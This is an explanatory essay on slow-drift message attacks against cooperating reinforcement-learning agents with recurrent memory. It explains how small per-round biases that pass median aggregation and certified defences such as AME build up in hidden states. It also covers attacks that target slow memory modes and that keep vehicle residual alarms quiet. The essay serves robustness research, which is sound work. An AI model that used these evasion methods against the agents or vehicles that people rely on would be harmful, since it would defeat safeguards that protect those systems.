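# Slow-drift message attacks on cooperating agents that have memory

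## Teams that communicate and remember

A slow-drift message attack, or drift attack, targets a team of cooperating software agents through the messages they send one another. An attacker who controls one teammate's messages adds a small error to each, choosing the errors for their combined effect over many steps. The team can limit how far one sender moves the result by combining all incoming messages with a median or a similar rule. But the limit applies to each step separately, so agents that carry memory from one step to the next can still take in a long series of small errors. The central question about drift attacks is when those errors build up and when they fade.

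The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward. Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent gets its own partial observation of the world's state, all agents act at once, and their joint action determines the next state and the reward.

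This model can be extended to let agents exchange messages. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in two steps. Agent i first computes a message m_i = f_i(o_i, h_i) from its observation o_i and its internal state h_i. It then aggregates the messages it receives from other agents into one vector, c_i, and bases its action on c_i and its own observation. The functions that produce the messages are usually neural networks, and the agents learn during training what to put in the messages. In that case, a message is a list of numbers with no agreed meaning outside the team.

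### Why the agents need a memory

A single observation is rarely enough for an agent to act on. In Traffic Junction, a standard test for communicating agents, each car sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it, so it can't see a car that has just driven out of view but is still on the road. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes the general problem as estimating the hidden state of the world from everything the agent has observed so far, while compressing that history into something small enough to act on.

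Recurrent neural networks do this with a hidden state, a vector that the network carries from one step to the next and rewrites each time. For an agent that receives messages, the update is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), own observation, aggregated message),

and the agent reads its action from h. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, built a well-known system of this kind. Each agent there has a hidden state of 128 numbers. At every step the network updates it from the agent's own observation and from the combined messages that the team sent one step earlier, and both the next action and the next outgoing message come from the result. There is no separate place for messages. Whatever a teammate sent ends up in the same 128 numbers as what the agent saw for itself.

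Other designs give messages a separate memory. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one for messages that arrive several steps late, in which a recurrent network takes in only messages and builds a running summary of what the team has sent. This makes old messages more useful, but a false message can also remain in the summary and distort later actions, whereas in an agent without memory it could distort only the action of that step.

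### How gates keep and discard information

Most recurrent agents use a network with gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, that sets how much of something passes through. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two of them, and Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write its update as

new h = (1 − z) × old h + z × candidate,

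separately for each number in the hidden state. The candidate is a proposed new value, which the network computes from the current input and the old state. The update gate z sets the mixture. With z at 0 the old value stays exactly as it was, and with z at 1 the candidate replaces it. The reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. Despite its name it does not clear the memory, because the term (1 − z) × old h carries the old value forward whatever the reset gate does.

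Suppose something disturbs one number in the hidden state and, for now, that the candidate does not depend on the old value. The share of the disturbance that remains after one step is then 1 − z, called the retention factor and written a. With z = 0.5, about a thousandth of the disturbance is left after ten steps. With z = 0.1, about 35 per cent is left after ten steps and half a per cent after fifty. With z = 0.01, 60 per cent is left after fifty steps.

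In a real GRU the candidate does depend on the old state, so a half-open gate does not guarantee forgetting. Wang and colleagues construct a small GRU with two numbers in its hidden state and both gates fixed at one half. One number follows the simple rule and loses half of its old content at each step. The other feeds back on itself. Whether it starts at 0 or at about 0.96, it stays there indefinitely, even though the network receives the same inputs in both cases.

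The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the other common design. It keeps a separate memory vector and uses three gates to control how much old content to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass to the rest of the network. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) credits these gates with the LSTM's ability to hold a compressed record of past observations. The gate on old content matters most for a drift attack because it has the same role as 1 − z in the GRU.

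The gates in a gated memory depend on the current input as well as the old state. In a communicating team, that input includes the aggregated message, so a false message can influence how much the receiver keeps as well as what it adds. Long retention does not have to come from training the memory. Wang and colleagues left the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting values and trained only the remaining parts, and the agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps. Their setup resets the hidden state to a fixed value at the start of each episode (one run of the task from start to finish), which erases anything left from the previous one, but there is no such reset within an episode.

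### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The receiver must combine the senders' messages before any of them can reach its hidden state. Suppose five senders report values of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 40 for the same quantity, and the sender that reports 40 is compromised.

The mean adds the values and divides by their number: 55 / 5 = 11. CommNet, one of the earliest systems with learned messages, averages messages this way. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests a version that replaces any message that fails to arrive with a vector of zeros. If one of N senders adds some amount to its message, the mean moves by 1/N of that amount, and the amount has no limit.

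The median is the middle value after sorting, here 4. It would still be 4 if the compromised sender reported 7 or 4,000. With an even number of values, it is usually the midpoint of the middle two. For messages that are vectors, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of each position separately. If three senders report (1, 5), (2, 1) and (3, 4), the result is (2, 4), which none of them sent. This does little harm if the numbers are map coordinates, but if they belong to a code that a neural network learned to read as a whole, there is no general reason to expect the mixture to mean anything sensible.

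The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 3, 4 and 6, with a mean of about 4.3. The number dropped at each end must be at least the number of compromised senders, so whoever sets it needs some idea of how many there could be. The trimmed mean uses more of the honest values than the median does, which helps when honest senders are noisy.

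Robust aggregation combines messages by a rule that limits how far a minority of senders can shift the result. The median and the trimmed mean are examples. Both came into machine learning mainly through distributed training, where a server combines proposed corrections to one model from many computers, some of which may be faulty. Communicating agents have more often used means or attention. In the version of attention used by Das and colleagues, each message carries a signature vector, the receiver's hidden state produces a query vector, and messages whose signatures match the query more closely get more weight. A compromised sender writes its own signature, so it can take almost all the weight if it can guess the query. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies the median to actions instead of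 messages. The receiver works out an action from each of many small subsets of the messages, then takes the median of those actions, or a majority vote if the actions are discrete.

The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are memoryless aggregators, which use only the current round's messages. Attention does use memory, because its query comes from the hidden state. ADMAC, a defence that Liu and colleagues describe, also uses memory, because the receiver scores the reliability of each message from its hidden state, its own observation and the message itself. This may well catch crude falsehoods better than a fixed rule, but a receiver whose memory is already slightly wrong will use that memory to judge new messages.

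### The attacker

In the threat model for a drift attack, the agents train in safe conditions, such as a simulator, and the attack begins after they are deployed. The attacker controls or alters the messages of the same teammates in every round. These compromised senders make up fewer than half of the teammates the receiver hears from, and the receiver does not know which they are.

Sun and colleagues assume nearly the same thing. In a team of N agents, the receiver gets N − 1 messages, and at every step the attacker may rewrite up to C of them in any way, with C < (N − 1)/2. Their definition does not require the C messages to come from the same senders each time. Fixing the senders makes the attacker somewhat weaker, and the receiver can then learn about each sender from its past messages. C must stay below half because a median offers no protection once half or more of the values are false.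 Sun and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that every channel takes effort to break into. That argument is less convincing for a fleet of identical machines running identical software, where one flaw could give an attacker access to all of them.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the receiver's network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker does not. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, study a black-box attacker that trains its own network to write harmful messages, using the drop in the team's reward as the training signal. This attacker still needs many practice episodes against the team or a good copy of it.

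In the attack by Xue and colleagues, the attacker is a compromised teammate. The agent acts and composes its messages as before, but the attacker's network adds a perturbation to each message before it goes out. A penalty during the attacker's training discourages large changes. With CommNet on a hunting task, the team's return fell by 40 per cent in one version and 33 per cent in the other, while the nearly random perturbations from early in the attacker's training did no visible damage. With TarMAC on Traffic Junction, the success rate fell from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent on the easy map. On the hard map it fell from 94.9 to about 89 per cent, a difference smaller than the stated margin of error. These results show that one teammate can do harm through messages alone. They are weak evidence about small biases, because the altered messages look quite different from the originals in the one case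 that Xue and colleagues show in detail.

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an outsider who alters messages in transit. The attacker has full white-box knowledge and can change some of the messages that reach a single victim, within a cap on the size of each change. In one set of trials the agents shared raw observations, and in the other they used RIAL, an older method in which agents pick from a small fixed set of messages. On the large Traffic Junction map, one attack, applied on about a quarter of the steps, raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to 13.55 when the cars shared observations. The same attack had almost no effect on cars that used RIAL. The harm a false message can do evidently depends a great deal on how the team communicates.

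Encryption and authentication can shut out an outsider who tampers with messages on the link, but not a compromised teammate, whose false messages carry valid credentials. An outsider can give one receiver a false copy of a message while everyone else gets the true one. Sun and colleagues point out that the source of the trouble is then hard to find, because the sender is honest and behaves normally. A receiver that keeps a record of each sender will blame an honest teammate for what happened on the link. For the receiver, though, the arithmetic of a drift attack is the same in both cases as long as the false messages always arrive under the same names, and the term "compromised sender" covers both.

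### Five drones

Five drones are looking for a rescue beacon on the ground. At each step, every drone sends the others its estimate of the beacon's position. Drone 1, the receiver, is flying through cloud and sees nothing useful, so its estimate, held in its hidden state, depends on its memory and the four incoming messages. It combines these with a coordinate-wise median. An attacker controls drone 5's messages.

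In a simplified example that uses only the east-west coordinate, the beacon is at 11 metres. Drones 2, 3 and 4 are honest but noisy, and report 9, 11 and 13 at every step. If drone 5 were honest and reported 11, the median of the four reports would be 11. The attacker makes it report 13, the same value as honest drone 4, which raises the median to 12. Drone 1 starts with the correct estimate and moves it a tenth of the way towards the median at each step, as a GRU with its update gate at 0.1 might do. Its estimate is 10 centimetres too far east after one step, 19 after two and 27 after three.

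## What a per-round guarantee promises

In the drone example, the median limits the damage. Even if Drone 5 reported a beacon a thousand kilometres to the east, the combined report would still be 12 metres, one metre off. The per-round bound is the largest shift that compromised senders can cause in the aggregated message in a single round.

Suppose four honest senders report −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for a quantity whose true value is 0. A compromised fifth sender can report any value.

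| Fifth message | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

A fifth message with the value 10 moves the mean to 2.0 but the median only to 0.1. The median is the third of the five sorted values, so with four honest values in place it stays between −0.1 and 0.1, inclusive, whatever the fifth message is.

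However, the median protects against large errors, and a drift attack doesn't need them. A report of 0.1 moves the median as far as a report of 1,000 does, so the attacker loses nothing by sending 0.1, which an honest sender has just reported too. Against a lie this small, the median does worse than the mean, which moves by only 0.02.

The bound depends on how spread out the honest messages are. If the honest senders had reported −2, −1, 1 and 2, the attacker could have moved the median by 1, but if they had all reported 0, the attacker could not have moved it at all. The receiver can't measure this spread exactly because it doesn't know which messages are honest.

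### Why some error always remains

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that, in general, no rule can remove the last 0.1. They study distributed training, but this part of their argument is purely statistical and applies to any list of messages.

Let δ be the fraction of senders that are compromised, and let ρ² be an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest messages. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule a robust aggregator if

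expected squared error ≤ c × δ × ρ²,

where the error is the distance from the average of the honest messages and c is a constant. The permitted error is zero if nobody is compromised or if all honest senders agree. For the four honest messages above, the average squared distance between two of them is about 0.067. With one sender in five compromised, δρ² is about 0.013, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.12. The median's worst shift of 0.1 is close to that.

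The proof that no rule can do better in general compares two situations that look the same to the receiver. Take 100 senders, with at most a fraction δ = 0.2 compromised and an honest spread of ρ = 1. In the first situation, everyone is honest and each sender reports 2.24 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is about 0.22. In the second, every honest sender reports 0, so the true mean is 0, but up to 20 compromised senders report 2.24 to reproduce the same pattern. The receiver gets the same kind of list both times, mostly zeros with about ten large values, so any answer it gives will be wrong in at least one situation. The median, for instance, returns 0 in both, which is wrong in the first. The squared gap between the two true means is δρ²/4, while the theorem gives the minimum error as δρ². Either way, the error grows with the honest spread, and adding more senders doesn't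 remove it if the same fraction is compromised.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if no honest value can exceed a known limit ρ, a receiver can cap every message at that limit and take the average, which leaves a smaller but still nonzero squared error of δ²ρ².

The median can also fail the paper's definition with no attacker. In one example, a skewed distribution has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and the gap remains however many honest senders there are. A team with skewed sensor noise would therefore have a constant bias in its aggregated messages even without an attack.

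The spread among honest messages is likely to be a bigger problem for communicating agents than it is in training. Karimireddy and colleagues treat honest senders as independent samples from one distribution, but teammates talk because they see different things, so their messages would differ even with perfect sensors. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that memoryless aggregators cannot remove the leftover error over many rounds of training.

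### The Ablated Message Ensemble

Sun and colleagues' Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) gives the fullest guarantee for communicating agents. During training, the agent acts at each step on a random subset of k messages and ignores the rest. After deployment, the same network proposes one action for every subset of k messages, and AME takes a vote or a median over these actions instead of over the messages.

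With nine agents, the receiver gets eight messages, which form 28 possible pairs. If two senders are compromised, the messages from the other six form 15 of those pairs. The remaining 13 pairs each contain at least one message that the attacker controls.

For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the pairs to be clean, so 15 out of 28 is just enough. Subsets of three would fail, since only 20 of the 56 possible triples would be clean. With three compromised senders, even pairs fail, and the agent would have to act on single messages. Single messages satisfy the condition as long as fewer than half of the senders are compromised, but an agent that can look at only one message at a time makes poor use of its teammates.

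For discrete actions, the winning action needs at least 14 votes. The attacker can influence at most 13, so at least one of those votes must come from a clean pair. The receiver can check this count at every step without knowing who is compromised.

When these conditions hold, AME's action certificate covers every possible false message. Sun and colleagues define the benign action set as all the actions that the network might choose given the receiver's history and a subset of true messages. A discrete action must belong to that set. A continuous action must lie, in each coordinate, between the lowest and highest values in the set. In their example, if true messages suggest driving a car at 40 and 50 miles per hour, then 45 is presumably safe too. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the range can be unsafe. If some pairs of true messages suggest passing a tree on the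 left and others on the right, the range includes driving into the tree.

The attacker still has some influence under the certificate, as it did with the median. Suppose the 15 clean pairs split their votes seven, seven and one among three actions. The attacker can add its 13 votes to the action with one vote, which then wins with 14. The certificate still holds, but the receiver takes an action that only one of the 15 clean pairs voted for.

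Another drawback of voting is that AME works best when honest messages overlap. If only one teammate knows something important, that information alone can't produce the 14 votes that the certificate needs, because each sender appears in just seven of the 28 pairs.

### What the experiments tested

Sun and colleagues tested AME in two main environments. In FoodCollector, nine agents with short-range sensors search a field for food of their own colour, and an agent that sees a teammate's food sends that teammate the location. An agent loses half a point on every step until it finds all its food, and another point whenever it touches poison. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and tell each other the demand they have observed. They lose points when their stock doesn't match demand.

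Some attackers sent random or scrambled messages, and others learned through reinforcement learning to minimize the victim's reward. Against the learned attackers, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate. Adversarial training, in which the agents practise against an attacker, did no better. When one or two senders were compromised, AME with pairs of messages earned nearly as much reward as it did without an attack. It also did better than the alternatives with three compromised senders, although the guarantee no longer applies there.

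This is good evidence for the per-round guarantee but much weaker evidence about drift. Although the learned attackers could plan over a whole episode of 200 steps in FoodCollector or 50 in InventoryManager, the agents had ordinary feed-forward networks, with no hidden state in which a bias could build up.

FoodCollector agents keep the latest message from each teammate in eight separate slots. If the same two senders are compromised throughout, at most two slots can ever hold false messages. But the threat model allows the attacker to switch senders between steps, which could leave old false messages in other slots and make the count of 15 clean pairs wrong.

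In one further test, messages do enter a recurrent memory. Nine agents look at small patches of a handwritten digit and exchange learned messages to try to identify it together. Each agent averages the messages it receives and feeds the result into two LSTMs. AME again held up much better than the undefended version, but each episode lasts only five steps, which leaves little time for a slow attack.

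### From one action to a whole episode

Sun and colleagues also prove reward certificates, which cover a whole episode rather than a single action. For discrete actions, if the counting conditions hold at every step, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest total that the trained network could get with no attacker, across all possible choices of subsets.

The proof matches each attacked run with a clean one. At the first step, the attacked agent takes an action that some clean pair recommended, so an agent in a clean run could have drawn that pair and done the same. The world then responds in the same way, so both agents make the same next observation, and the same argument applies to each later step.

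The resulting floor may be very low. Over 200 steps there are 28^200 possible sequences of pairs, and an attacker may be able to steer the agent towards one of the worst. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the floor from training runs, but those runs draw pairs at random, so they will almost never produce the worst sequence.

The certificate for continuous actions has a different form:

reward under attack ≥ clean reward − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

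Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the certified range, and ε_P is the largest difference between the probability distributions they give for the next state. V_max is the largest possible size of the total reward, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the possible loss over all later steps.

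With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, V_max is 100. Even if ε_R is zero, an ε_P of only 0.01 allows a loss of 99. The bound is even looser when motion is deterministic, because two slightly different accelerations lead to two different positions with certainty. ε_P then takes its maximum value of 2, however close those positions are. The certificate is still correct, but it guarantees nothing useful in many physical tasks.

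Both proofs also depend on what the receiver's history contains. Sun and colleagues treat the history, τ, as separate from the current messages, calling it the agent's "own interaction history" in one place and its "observation history" in another. In their algorithm, the agent receives messages, makes its observation and updates τ, but they don't specify whether the messages go into it. The proof in the appendix effectively assumes that they don't, because it uses the same τ for the attacked run and the clean one. This is valid if τ holds only what the agent itself has seen and done, but not if τ includes a hidden state that the network has updated from earlier messages.

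In the drone example, drone 1's estimate is 27 centimetres too far east after three rounds of false reports. Suppose drone 5 then reports the truth. The median in the fourth round is exactly right, and drone 1 corrects a tenth of its error, leaving its estimate 24 centimetres off. If drone 1 now flies to its estimated position, that action counts as benign because true messages in the fourth round produced it. The definition compares true and false messages only in the current round and takes the damaged memory as given. The matching argument fails here because no clean run with the same honest reports would have led to that estimate.

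The continuous proof has the same problem. It treats the benign actions as a function of the world's state, but a recurrent agent's actions also depend on its hidden state. One could count the hidden state as part of the world's state, but then a false message would change the next state directly, and ε_P measures only changes that come from the agent's action.

A recurrent version of AME would also need a rule for what to remember. Running a recurrent network on 28 pairs gives 28 new hidden states and 28 proposed actions. AME's definitions specify how to combine the actions but not the hidden states. The agent could take a coordinate-wise median of the hidden states, but this would again leave a small error in each round, now in the agent's memory.

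The inference from "bounded in each round" to "safe over the episode" therefore needs four premises:

1. In every round, the attacker controls few enough messages for the bound to hold.
2. When the bound holds, the receiver's action is one that true messages could have produced, given what it remembers.
3. What the receiver remembers could also have arisen in a run without an attacker. **Memory of past messages breaks this premise.**
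4. Every run that could arise without an attacker earns an acceptable reward.

The limit on the attacker is an assumption. The action certificate establishes that the action fits the memory, though only to within a range for continuous actions. Whether every clean run is acceptable depends on the task and the training. When the agent remembers only its own observations and actions, the matching argument establishes the premise about memory one step at a time, so the premise needs no separate support. Once messages enter the hidden state, however, neither the median nor the vote supports the premise.

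### Keeping messages out of memory, or certifying the total

One way to preserve the premise is to keep messages out of the hidden state, as Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) do with ADMAC in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. The GRU takes in only the agent's own observations. The agent scores each message's reliability, uses that score to weight the action preferences the message produces, and adds them to its own preferences for the current step. The agent also uses its memory to judge its teammates, and a false message can affect that memory only indirectly, by leading the agent somewhere it makes different observations.

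The drawback is that the agent forgets what it was told. If a teammate reports a target once and the receiver can't act on it immediately, the receiver loses the information by the next step. ADMAC also lacks a guarantee like AME's, because its scores come from a trained classifier that may rate a false message as reliable. Yu and colleagues report better results than AME in three tasks, but their attacker alters each message with a fixed probability and, in its adversarial form, targets the agent's choice at the current step. It doesn't carry out a sustained attack through the same senders.

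Another approach is to measure or certify the result of the whole episode. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reports win rates under attack, including 60.4 per cent for a defended version of T2MAC, an existing communication system. A win rate reflects everything that happens during a game, but only for the attack the researchers ran.

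Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. They point out that guarantees for individual steps can establish a guarantee for the total, but that a failure at even one step can leave the total without any useful guarantee. In their method, the agent adds random noise to every observation before acting. The attacker may adapt to everything that has happened so far and may spend its effort unevenly, but the combined size of its perturbations must stay within a budget B:

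√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ B,

where ε_t is the perturbation at step t. The proof does not require the agent or its environment to be memoryless, so it allows for a recurrent agent. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) pursues the same goal by solving convex optimisation problems, again for attackers that adapt.

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on four single-agent tasks: Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and Mountain Car. In Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents earned under a practical attack. In principle, a communicating agent could combine its messages with a median, which would limit the perturbation in each round, and add the same noise to the result. But if the attacker can shift the median by 0.1 in every round, the perturbations reach a combined size of 1 after 100 rounds and 2 after 400. A certificate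 for a fixed budget of B = 1 would therefore cover only the first 100 rounds. Covering more rounds would require more noise, which would worsen the agent's performance when nobody is attacking.

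## How small biases add up in a hidden state

The effect of a drift attack depends on how much of each false message is still in the receiver's memory when the next one arrives. To calculate it, take one number in the hidden state and compare two runs of the same episode, one with the attack and one without. Let e(t) be the difference between the two runs after t steps. If a is the retention factor and b is the amount that each new false message adds, then

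e(t+1) = a × e(t) + b.

With no error at the start, the error is b after one step, ab + b after two and a²b + ab + b after three. After T steps it is

e(T) = b × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)).

Multiplying the bracket by 1 − a cancels everything except 1 − a^T, so if a is below 1,

e(T) = b(1 − a^T) / (1 − a).

When a is below 1, a^T shrinks towards zero over a long attack, and the error levels off at b / (1 − a). If a is exactly 1, earlier biases don't fade, and the error is bT, which grows without limit.

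Suppose that b is 0.1, the most one compromised sender could move the median in the five-sender example, and that the whole shift enters the memory.

| Retention factor a | Error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | none |

The difference between these memories is hard to see in short tests. After five steps, which is the length of an episode in AME's digit test, the error is 0.41 at a = 0.9 and 0.49 at a = 0.99.

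The attack may do harm only if the error reaches a threshold. If the receiver changes its decision once the error reaches 2, the attack never succeeds with a retention factor of a = 0.9, however long it lasts. At a = 0.99 it succeeds after 23 steps, only three more than with perfect memory (a = 1). The retention factor also affects how quickly the receiver recovers. If the attacker stops after 100 steps and 100 honest steps follow, the error is practically zero at a = 0.9, 2.3 at a = 0.99 and still 10 at a = 1.

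### Averaging and adding up

In the drone example, the median is one metre too far east. At each step, drone 1 keeps nine tenths of its old error and adds a tenth of a metre, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Its error approaches one metre, the same as the error in the median.

The error in memory approaches the error in the messages because a GRU's update gate z sets both the retention factor, 1 − z, and the share of the new value that enters the memory. If the aggregated message is off by β and the candidate copies the message, each round adds a bias of b = zβ, and the limit is zβ / z = β. A smaller z slows the buildup of error but doesn't change its limit. The error in a memory that averages this way never exceeds the error in the messages it receives, so the per-round bound also limits the total.

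The estimate's error can grow larger than the error in any single message only if the memory adds the messages up. Suppose the beacon is on a raft, and the drones report how far it has moved since the last step. Drone 1 has to add up the median reports from each step to know where the raft is. If the attacker shifts each median by 10 centimetres in the same direction, the estimate is 10 metres off after 100 steps. Later honest reports don't correct it, because each covers only the latest movement.

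An LSTM can add up its inputs because it has separate gates for keeping and writing, and both can be close to 1. A GRU can do it too. If the candidate is the old value plus the message, the update becomes

new h = (1 − z) × old h + z × (old h + message) = old h + z × message,

and the old value survives in full whatever z is. (This works only while the values are small, since the candidate passes through a function that flattens out near −1 and 1.)

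It matters a great deal whether the messages describe a quantity or a change in it. This is easy to check for hand-designed messages, but nobody knows in advance which one learned messages will describe, and the same message may describe both.

### Biases that change sign

If each bias is instead +0.1 or −0.1 at random, as noise from an honest agent might be, the variances add up under perfect memory (a = 1). Each step contributes 0.1² = 0.01, so after 100 steps the variance is 1 and the typical error is about 1.0, compared with 10 for a bias that always has the same sign. At a = 0.99 the typical error is 0.66, compared with 6.3 for the same-sign bias, and at a = 0.9 it is 0.23, compared with 1.0.

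With perfect memory, the accumulated error from a constant bias grows in proportion to the episode length T, while the error from random noise grows in proportion to √T. A team that copes well with noisy messages may therefore still fail against a drift attack in which each error is the same size as the noise.

Skewed sensor noise gives the median a constant bias. This bias adds up in the hidden state just as one from an attack would, unless the network learned to offset it during training.

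### Why direction matters

A hidden state usually has dozens or hundreds of numbers that influence one another. For small errors, a matrix A replaces the retention factor:

e(t+1) = A e(t) + b,

where e and b are now vectors. Some directions, the eigenvectors of A, keep their direction when A acts on them and only change in length, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each behaves like a one-number memory with its eigenvalue as the retention factor. These separate patterns are the modes of the system. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means the network forgets that mode within a few steps, and one of 0.99 means it remembers it for hundreds.

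A false message can reach a long-lived mode indirectly. Take a hidden state with two numbers:

new first = 0.99 × first + 0.5 × second,
new second = 0.5 × second.

If the attacker adds 0.1 to the second number at every step, the error in that number settles at only 0.2. But half of that error is added to the first number at each step, so the first number's error approaches 10. Adding 0.1 directly to the first number at every step has the same effect on it. If the attacker instead adds 0.1 to the first number and subtracts 0.098 from the second, the effects almost cancel, and neither number ends up off by more than about 0.2. Attacks of similar size can therefore produce errors that differ by a factor of 50.

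Trained networks have such long-lived modes. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In each network, they found about 500 hidden states that barely change without input, and calculated the eigenvalues around them. Nearly all modes faded quickly. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted about 1,000 steps and the next two about 100.

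The LSTM used the slow mode to keep a running score. Words such as "amazing" pushed the hidden state one way along a line, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. A lifetime of 1,000 steps corresponds to a retention factor of about 0.999 per step. Over an average review of 175 words, a constant bias along the line would build up to 92 per cent of the total it would reach with no forgetting. The line was also aligned with the direction from which the network read its answer, so the longest-lasting information determined the output.

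An attacker with white-box knowledge can calculate which changes to a message affect the slow mode. A coordinate-wise median still lets the attacker choose the sign of the shift in each position. Suppose a message has 16 numbers, each with a weight of 0.25 in the slow mode, and the attacker can shift each by 0.1. Shifts with random signs typically move the slow mode by 0.1 in total, while shifts that all have the same sign move it by 0.4, and the attacker can repeat this at every step. A black-box attacker has to find the right combination of signs by trial and error.

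These are text classifiers, and their task is to add up evidence, so one would expect them to have a long-lived mode. Whether communicating agents learn something similar presumably depends on whether their task requires it.

### A bound for nonlinear networks

A matrix describes the network only near one hidden state. For a guarantee that covers every state, researchers usually rely on a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on how much a function can magnify the difference between two inputs. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if there is a number λ below 1 such that

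‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

for all hidden states h and h′ and every input x. In other words, if two copies of the network receive the same input, their hidden states always move closer together. Mathematicians call such a function a contraction.

In an attacked run the message differs as well. If a message error of size β can move the next hidden state by at most Lβ, then

‖e(t+1)‖ ≤ λ‖e(t)‖ + Lβ.

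This is the original recursion with an inequality, so the error after T steps is at most Lβ(1 − λ^T) / (1 − λ). For the simplest recurrent network, h = tanh(W × old h + U × x), we can take λ to be the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch any vector.

The bound is often very loose. In the two-number example above, the largest stretching factor is 1.14, even though both eigenvalues are below 1. With a bias of length 0.1, the bound after 100 steps is about 250,000, while the true error can never exceed 15. The bound is this loose because it is calculated as if the error pointed in the worst direction at every step, but after one step the matrix has turned the error towards a direction that it stretches less.

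The bound is even looser for nonlinear networks. It uses the activation function's steepest slope everywhere, but tanh has a slope of 1 only at zero, and the slope falls to 0.42 at an input of 1. The bound also covers hidden states that the network never reaches in practice.

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, took 20 LSTMs with random weights and computed for each a number that guarantees stability if it is below 1. They then worked out more carefully which states each network could reach. This lowered the number by 32 per cent on average and brought it below 1 for all 20, without any change to the networks themselves. So if a network fails this kind of test, the influence of its past inputs may still fade.

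### A theorem from control engineering

The same sum appears in work on attacks against vehicles. A vehicle's control system usually has an estimator, which keeps a running estimate of quantities such as position and speed. The estimator predicts the next sensor reading, then corrects its estimate by part of the residual, which is the gap between the prediction and the reading. An alarm goes off if the residual gets too large. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) calculate what happens if false readings shift the residual by the same small amount at every step.

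Their integrated-bias theorem applies to linear systems. In a mode with eigenvalue λ, if c is the part of the constant shift that feeds the mode, the error after n steps has the size

c × (λ + λ² + … + λⁿ).

This is the hidden-state sum delayed by one step. On a stable mode, with λ between −1 and 1, the error levels off at cλ / (1 − λ). On a marginal mode, with λ = 1, the error grows by c at every step, or faster if several such modes feed into one another. On an unstable mode, with |λ| above 1, it grows geometrically. The attacker would then have to send increasingly extreme readings to keep the residual small, and ud din and colleagues conclude that those readings would no longer pass as normal.

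They also tested a learned attack in two settings. In the first, a simulated electric car changed lanes at about 20 kilometres per hour while the attacker falsified its sideways position, one of its three sensor readings. The car was at one point 2.51 metres off course and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane. The residual alarm went off no more often than in normal driving. In the second, a simulated truck ran under cruise control on a test rig with real communication hardware, and its speed deviated by up to 7.7 kilometres per hour.

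The car's sideways position is a marginal mode because a small error in heading moves the car a little further sideways at every step, and nothing in the car's motion brings it back. The result fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the theorem assumes a constant shift in the residual and the attack could vary.

All of this is only an analogy for communicating agents. In the theorem, λ describes how the vehicle moves, while a describes what a neural network retains. Ud din and colleagues also study a single vehicle, with no teammates and no robust aggregation.

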